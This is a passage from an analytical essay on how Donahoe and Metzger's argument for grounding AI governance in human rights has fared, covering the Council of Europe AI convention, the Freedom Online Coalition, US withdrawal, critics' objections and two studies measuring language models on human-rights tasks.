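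Governments must address the risks from private companies' AI, but they can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations to those companies or take other measures. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply them through its AI Act, which binds companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU.

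By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Of the four governments that did best in the 2020 review, Norway signed individually, while Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands take part through the EU.

The treaty is therefore not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state. Countries from the rest of the world can join only once the treaty is in force, so China's absence from the list is weak evidence of its views.

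If the EU's 27 members count separately, the signatories represent 47 countries, about a quarter of the UN's membership. That is well short of a majority, so the prediction that reluctant states would follow most of the international community remains untested.

### The United Nations and the Freedom Online Coalition

The United Nations held the kind of global negotiation that Donahoe and Metzger had feared, and it produced the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The compact's follow-up includes an intergovernmental Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel on AI.

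A year later, it was still uncertain how much weight these bodies will give to human rights. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights (2025)* welcomed both bodies but called on governments to include human rights in the bodies' "mandates, structures, deliberations, priorities, and outputs". Its signatories also wanted the UN's human-rights office to take part in the process. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reported that members of the Coalition's advisory network, on which Donahoe once served, later made a similar appeal about the Global Dialogue. These appeals suggest that human rights were not yet secure in the new institutions, which lends some support to the article's worry, but they are not evidence that anyone has weakened the UDHR.

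The Coalition is a group of governments that promote human rights online. It had 32 members when it issued its first statement on AI and human rights in November 2020, and 42 by December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement* (2024). The 2025 statement had 21 endorsements at its launch, and ICNL's *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* later put the total at 24 countries. Even if all 24 were members, a large minority of the Coalition had not signed.

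The signatories asked for much of what Donahoe and Metzger had wanted. They said governments should "encourage and where appropriate, require" companies to carry out human-rights due diligence in line with the UNGPs, which means looking for possible harms and acting on them. They also called on governments not to build, use or export AI that can predictably undermine human rights. They extended due diligence to the ability to "reverse or deactivate systems" that cause unforeseen harm, which addresses a small part of a problem the article had set aside, losing control of AI. They were more timid about remedies, suggesting only that governments "explore" legal frameworks with enforceable provisions.

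### The United States and China

Seven months after the launch, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Coalition. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he told agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies as soon as possible. The list also includes the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. It does not include the AI convention, and the United States is still listed as a signatory to that treaty but has not ratified it.

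The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gave the general reason that these bodies "no longer serve American interests". The practical effect may be smaller than it looks. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) called the symbolism obvious but the practical impact harder to measure, because the administration had already been disengaging from some of the organisations.

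The United States' withdrawal from the Coalition is the event that fits the article's forecast worst. Its State Department had employed Donahoe to promote digital freedom only a few years earlier. Donahoe and Metzger expected the threat to human rights to come from authoritarian governments, and in her 2020 interview Donahoe said that China was "leading the way" among governments that would like to see the whole framework disappear. Nothing in the convention or the Coalition's statement obliges China to change course. Their strategy depends on democracies setting an example, and it is in trouble if the most important democracy for AI no longer wants to set one.

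### Companies

Donahoe and Metzger thought that global technology companies "would be wise to emphasize" human rights and the UNGPs, even if they kept their own ethical principles too. Microsoft, whose impact assessments they had recommended as a model, has continued to associate itself with this approach. A Microsoft representative was on the panel that launched the Coalition's 2025 statement, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action*. In October 2026, the company signed an agreement with the Council of Europe (2026) to work together to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

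Microsoft's agreement goes further than most ethics statements because it is with an organisation that has its own human-rights standards. But it is a framework for cooperation and is unlikely to give someone harmed by a Microsoft product a new place to complain. The EU's decision to apply the convention through the AI Act will probably matter more to companies. A firm that sells AI in the EU has to follow that law whatever its own principles are, and whether or not its home government has ratified the convention.

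## How other writers cited, used and disputed the argument

Writers who cite Donahoe and Metzger's article mostly mention it in a single line, in a list of works in favor of using human rights to guide AI. Two works make more use of it, both on catastrophic or long-term risks from AI, even though the article contains little about such risks.

### Works that cite the article

In a typical mention, Su's *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (2022) cites the article in a footnote, under Donahoe's name alone. The footnote also lists Risse, Latonero and others whom Su credits with stressing a human-rights-based approach since 2018. Su adds that, with a few exceptions, how the approach would work in practice remains an open question. That is a fair complaint about the article, which recommended impact assessments and remedies but did not say who would enforce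 them.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) discuss the article in a few sentences of *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*. They credit Donahoe and Metzger with showing that human rights put people at the centre, cover a wide range of concerns and rest on a broad global consensus, and say they build especially on the last two. They do not mention the remaining advantage in Donahoe and Metzger's account, the division of duties between governments and companies, although it was one of the article's better arguments.

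Their proposal covers advanced AI systems that act without human guidance. They separate such a system's goals from its limits, and base the limits on negative human rights, which are rights not to be harmed or interfered with, such as the rights to life and property. A convention would list the rights, and adjudicators would rule on disputed cases. Developers would train the AI to predict how the adjudicators would judge each plan it considers, and to discard any plan they would probably find violates those rights.

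This gives engineers a definition of respecting human rights that they could train a model on, which the article lacked. But adjudicators would have ruled on few novel situations, where a correct prediction from a powerful system would matter most. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that they offer no concrete technical solution and that some of their arguments assume very capable AI. They also set aside military uses, as well as positive rights such as education, for which they see the state as the natural duty-bearer. This excludes autonomous weapons and most help for displaced workers, and with them much of the breadth they praised.

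In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues drafted recommendations developers could use right away, intended for the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They consider protecting human rights a critical part of reducing catastrophic risks. In the 2023 revision, they name Donahoe and Metzger among the "relevant work" on the subject, then list questions for developers, grouped by article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

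| UDHR articles | What developers should ask about | Change from the 2019 article |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Biased data and unfair algorithmic decisions | Almost none |
| 3 | Effects of algorithmic decisions on life and personal security | Weapons dropped |
| 12 | Surveillance and poorly protected personal information | Surveillance added |
| 18 and 19 | Expressing opinions and practising religion | Article 18 added, content algorithms dropped |
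| 20 and 21 | Association, assembly and democratic participation | Human agency dropped |
| 23 and 25 | Decent work, and the living standards of displaced workers | Almost none |

Barrett and colleagues seem to have borrowed their list of rights from Donahoe and Metzger. Both works pair Article 20 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) with Article 21, and Article 23 with Article 25, and both use the phrases "right to life and personal security" and "displacement of human workers". Both also put equal protection under Article 2 instead of Article 7, a mistake that two groups reading the Declaration separately would be unlikely to share. However, Barrett and colleagues say only that they based their guidance heavily on the UDHR and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and both groups could have drawn on a common source.

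The biggest change Barrett and colleagues make is to drop Articles 8 to 11, which Donahoe and Metzger used for both remedies and due process. The new checklist bases remedies on UNGPs 28 to 31, which cover complaint procedures outside the courts, and omits due process. That omission is understandable in a checklist for companies, but the developer of a sentencing tool like COMPAS could answer every question without considering whether a defendant can challenge the score at a fair hearing.

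NIST guidance offers a route to enforcement that the article does not discuss. Barrett and colleagues point out that insurers or courts may expect developers to show reasonable use of this guidance as part of taking due care. A voluntary question about human rights could then matter in a lawsuit, if NIST or the courts took it up.

### The parallel case

The article's influence is hard to judge because so many people were making the same argument. Lane, in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, observes that support for an approach based on human-rights law has grown among academics and practitioners, and gives other works as examples. Five months after Donahoe and Metzger's article, Saslow and Lorenz made their own case against relying on ethics. *AI Governance by Human Rights Centered Design* calls human-rights standards the most promising basis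 for AI ethics, but only for "many (albeit not all)" of the concerns.

Chatham House made a similar political argument in 2023. Donahoe and Metzger had expected governments negotiating a new framework to produce a weaker one, while Chatham House expected geopolitical deadlock to prevent effective cooperation on a new one at all. It also found that many sets of AI principles still did not mention human rights, and that only about 15 percent of those that did used them as a framework, so the argument seems to have persuaded academics faster than the people writing the principles.

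Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, made the case for a human rights approach to machine-learning researchers without citing the article. They start from a problem Donahoe and Metzger barely touch, which is that Western researchers build most of the methods for making AI fair, and companies use those methods in countries whose people had no say in the values behind them. Prabhakaran and colleagues want researchers to state their values openly, and they propose human rights because people from many moral traditions already accept them.

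### Enforcement and capture by companies

Su supports a role for human-rights law but doubts that it can force anyone to do much. Companies will probably put profit first when it conflicts with rights, and a victim's most familiar remedy is a domestic lawsuit. An algorithm in Arkansas cut care for severely disabled people so drastically that some spent hours alone without food, toilets or medicine, until a court blocked it. A British court ruled that police use of facial recognition had violated human-rights and data-protection law, but did not halt all such use.

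These cases went reasonably well because both countries have working courts. Su contrasts them with SenseNets, a company whose facial recognition China has used in the surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang. Even if someone proved that the company was systematically violating human rights, victims would have no clear legal remedy and could only hope that public opinion turned against it. Donahoe and Metzger's framework has the least practical force against authoritarian misuse, which is perhaps what worried them most.

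Su replies that domestic law informed by human rights is still better than a company's own ethics code. This is right but limited, because the outcome then depends on the quality of the domestic law. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that global deliberations have largely settled on non-binding recommendations and best practices. The Council of Europe's convention would be an exception once it enters into force.

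Companies can also adopt the language and procedures of human rights without changing much. Su's best example is Facebook, which commissioned an outside impact assessment of its operations in Myanmar. A UN investigation had concluded that the company played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority. According to Su, the assessors found that Facebook had not caused or contributed to any human-rights harm there. Under the UNGPs, that wording means Facebook need not provide a remedy. Latonero and Aaina Agarwal later found that the assessment had not adequately covered the most important effects of Facebook's product in the country.

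Su also describes Nevsun, a Canadian mining company whose human-rights policy incorporated the UNGPs. In 2015 an outside auditor called the risk of child labour at its mine in Eritrea "remote". In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court rejected Nevsun's argument that workers alleging torture should bring their claim in Eritrea, which allowed a lawsuit to go ahead in Canada. The torture allegation is compatible with the auditor's finding, since a low risk of one abuse is little evidence that the risk of others is low.

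This is a problem for Donahoe and Metzger, who rely on impact assessments to make companies act. Worse, Su adds, a company could use its assessment as evidence against the people it harmed. Latonero and Agarwal still think assessments are worthwhile if they examine social as well as technical factors. That would improve them, but someone other than the company probably also needs to choose the assessor, and a court or regulator needs the power to reject the result.

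### Structural causes and collective goods

Another complaint is that human-rights law deals with one victim at a time. Su cites the historian Samuel Moyn, who calls human rights a "powerless companion" to the widening gap between rich and poor. Su also cites studies finding that lawsuits over social rights in poorer countries have tended to benefit the middle and upper classes. A person can use the right to privacy to challenge a police camera, but the lawsuit will do little about an economy in which many companies make money by collecting personal data.

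Similarly, Article 23 of the UDHR might help someone who has lost a job to AI claim unemployment support, but the declaration barely addresses who should receive the profits from automation. Chatham House suggests that economic and social rights give governments a basis for considering how to share AI's benefits. These rights do provide a basis, but a government could cite them to support many different tax policies.

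Su replies that human-rights law can reach beyond individual cases. One example is a 2021 decision by Canadian privacy authorities that Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance. This is fairly weak evidence, since the authorities were applying federal and provincial privacy laws. The European Court of Human Rights is a better example, because it has required states to change their institutions in several cases about torture and the right to life.

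Prabhakaran and colleagues mostly concede the related complaint that rights leave out collective goods and the fair distribution of wealth. They say human rights cover a set of especially important claims, not the whole of AI ethics, so respecting them is "necessary but not sufficient". They also agree that other things matter when they answer the objection that human rights neglect animals and other non-human life.

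This answer is sensible, but Donahoe and Metzger cannot adopt it without giving up their claim to address the full range of concerns. In some cases, they could have used more of the UDHR. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* discusses AI systems that leave out minority languages or exploit artists' work without consent, and argues that groups as well as individuals should be able to seek a remedy. Article 27 of the UDHR protects participation in cultural life, but Donahoe and Metzger do not include it in their mapping.

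### Western origin and vagueness

Some critics consider human rights a Western idea that richer countries impose on everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that Western governments and campaign groups have sometimes used rights claims for political ends. But they note that the UDHR's drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and that newly independent countries helped shape the later covenants. Anti-colonial movements, indigenous peoples and protesters in the Arab Spring have all claimed human rights for themselves.

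People have used human rights to resist Western rule, which makes it hard to call the idea purely Western. How people have used human rights is stronger evidence on this point than who sat on a committee in the 1940s. The alternative, AI ethics guidelines, looks worse by this standard, since Su cites a study that found none from Africa or Latin America. This doesn't show that countries agree on what a right requires in a particular case, and Prabhakaran and colleagues don't claim that they do. They treat human rights as a baseline that communities can add to.

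Chatham House answers the charge that human rights are too vague to guide AI. It points to the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, which the UN Human Rights Committee applies, for example, to restrictions on peaceful assembly. Courts have adapted such tests to new technology before, as when the European Court of Human Rights developed new tests for intelligence agencies that intercept online communications in bulk.

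Chatham House also thinks these tests lead to more moderate conclusions than campaigners suggest. It argues that human-rights law does not require a ban on facial recognition if a government has good safety or security reasons for using it and sets proper limits. That is more guidance than many ethics statements offer, though courts could still disagree about the proper limits.

### Turning rights into measurements

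According to Su, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued in 2021 that it was time to go beyond calls for a human-rights approach and put its essential ingredients in place. Two recent studies, neither of which cites Donahoe and Metzger, tried to do part of this by measuring how language models affect or judge human rights.

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turned the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights into a method for testing models. An evaluator picks a task that could affect people's rights, measures how models behave on it, and rates the risk to each right. The rating depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, how many people and which groups it affects, and whether it can be repaired.

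They tried this on news headlines about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. They collected articles from 14 news organisations and had five models write headlines for them, using 12 versions of the instructions. Across all models, 53.3 percent of headlines explicitly corrected the claim, 28.2 percent corrected it implicitly and 18.5 percent did not correct it. The share that did not correct it was lowest for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (13.8 percent) and highest for Llama 4 Maverick (24.8 percent). But 72.8 percent of Claude's headlines that did not correct the claim mentioned ethnicity, the highest rate of the five models.

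The percentages are rough because the keyword program that sorted the headlines matched the researchers' own labels only about 79 percent of the time. Some of the failures also look harmless, such as a headline about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population, which does not repeat the claim about pets.

The final ratings are harder to defend. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although the models significantly amplified an article's political slant in only 3.0 percent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 percent. The rating also took into account that the models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did, but it is debatable whether that interferes with a reader's freedom of thought. The numbers make the disagreement easier to see, but a person still has to decide what counts as a violation. Raman and colleagues warn that organisations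 could adopt their framework for public relations without making real changes, the same worry Su has about impact assessments.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, studied language models' own judgements about limits on human rights. These judgements matter because governments have begun using language models in legal settings. A court in Shenzhen uses one to help judges draft opinions, and the British Home Office has tested them on information for asylum cases.

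The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write scenarios in which a government restricts a right. The scenarios covered 24 articles of the UDHR, two levels of severity and three situations (normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster), which makes 144 scenarios, or 1,152 after translation into eight languages. The researchers put these to eleven models and used GPT-4.1 to score the written answers from 1 (strongly rejecting the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

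Models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, and accepted limits more often when they were mild or when the government was responding to a natural disaster. Samway and colleagues suggest that the models favour freedom from interference over entitlements, but their results fit this only loosely, because two of the three rights on which models most readily accepted limits were property and freedom of movement, which are freedoms from interference.

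A high score can be legally sound. Human-rights law allows governments to limit many rights when the limit is necessary and proportionate, but it never allows torture. A model that accepts a mild travel restriction after an earthquake and rejects torture is applying the law about right. The study has no answer key based on court decisions, so its scores don't separate sensible exceptions from bad ones. Four volunteers judged 20 of the scenarios, and nine of the eleven models differed significantly from them in their written answers, mostly by endorsing more restrictions. This difference is a useful warning, but it comes from a very small sample of people.

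The inconsistencies are more worrying, because they are a problem whichever answer is correct. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on the same scenarios, and most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Instructions changed the scores even more. The researchers told the models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority, and the average score in English differed by 3.10 points between the two roles, on a scale that spans four points. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without instructions and nearly 5 as a defender of government authority.

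These results are a problem for Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal. A system that screens its own plans by predicting a court's ruling should make the same prediction in every language, and an operator should not be able to change that prediction with a sentence about loving authority. Samway and colleagues tested models available between June and October 2025, and newer models' answers may vary less. Claude Sonnet 4 was already fairly resistant, averaging only 2.4 when told to defend government authority, though it was less resistant in Romanian and Chinese than in English.
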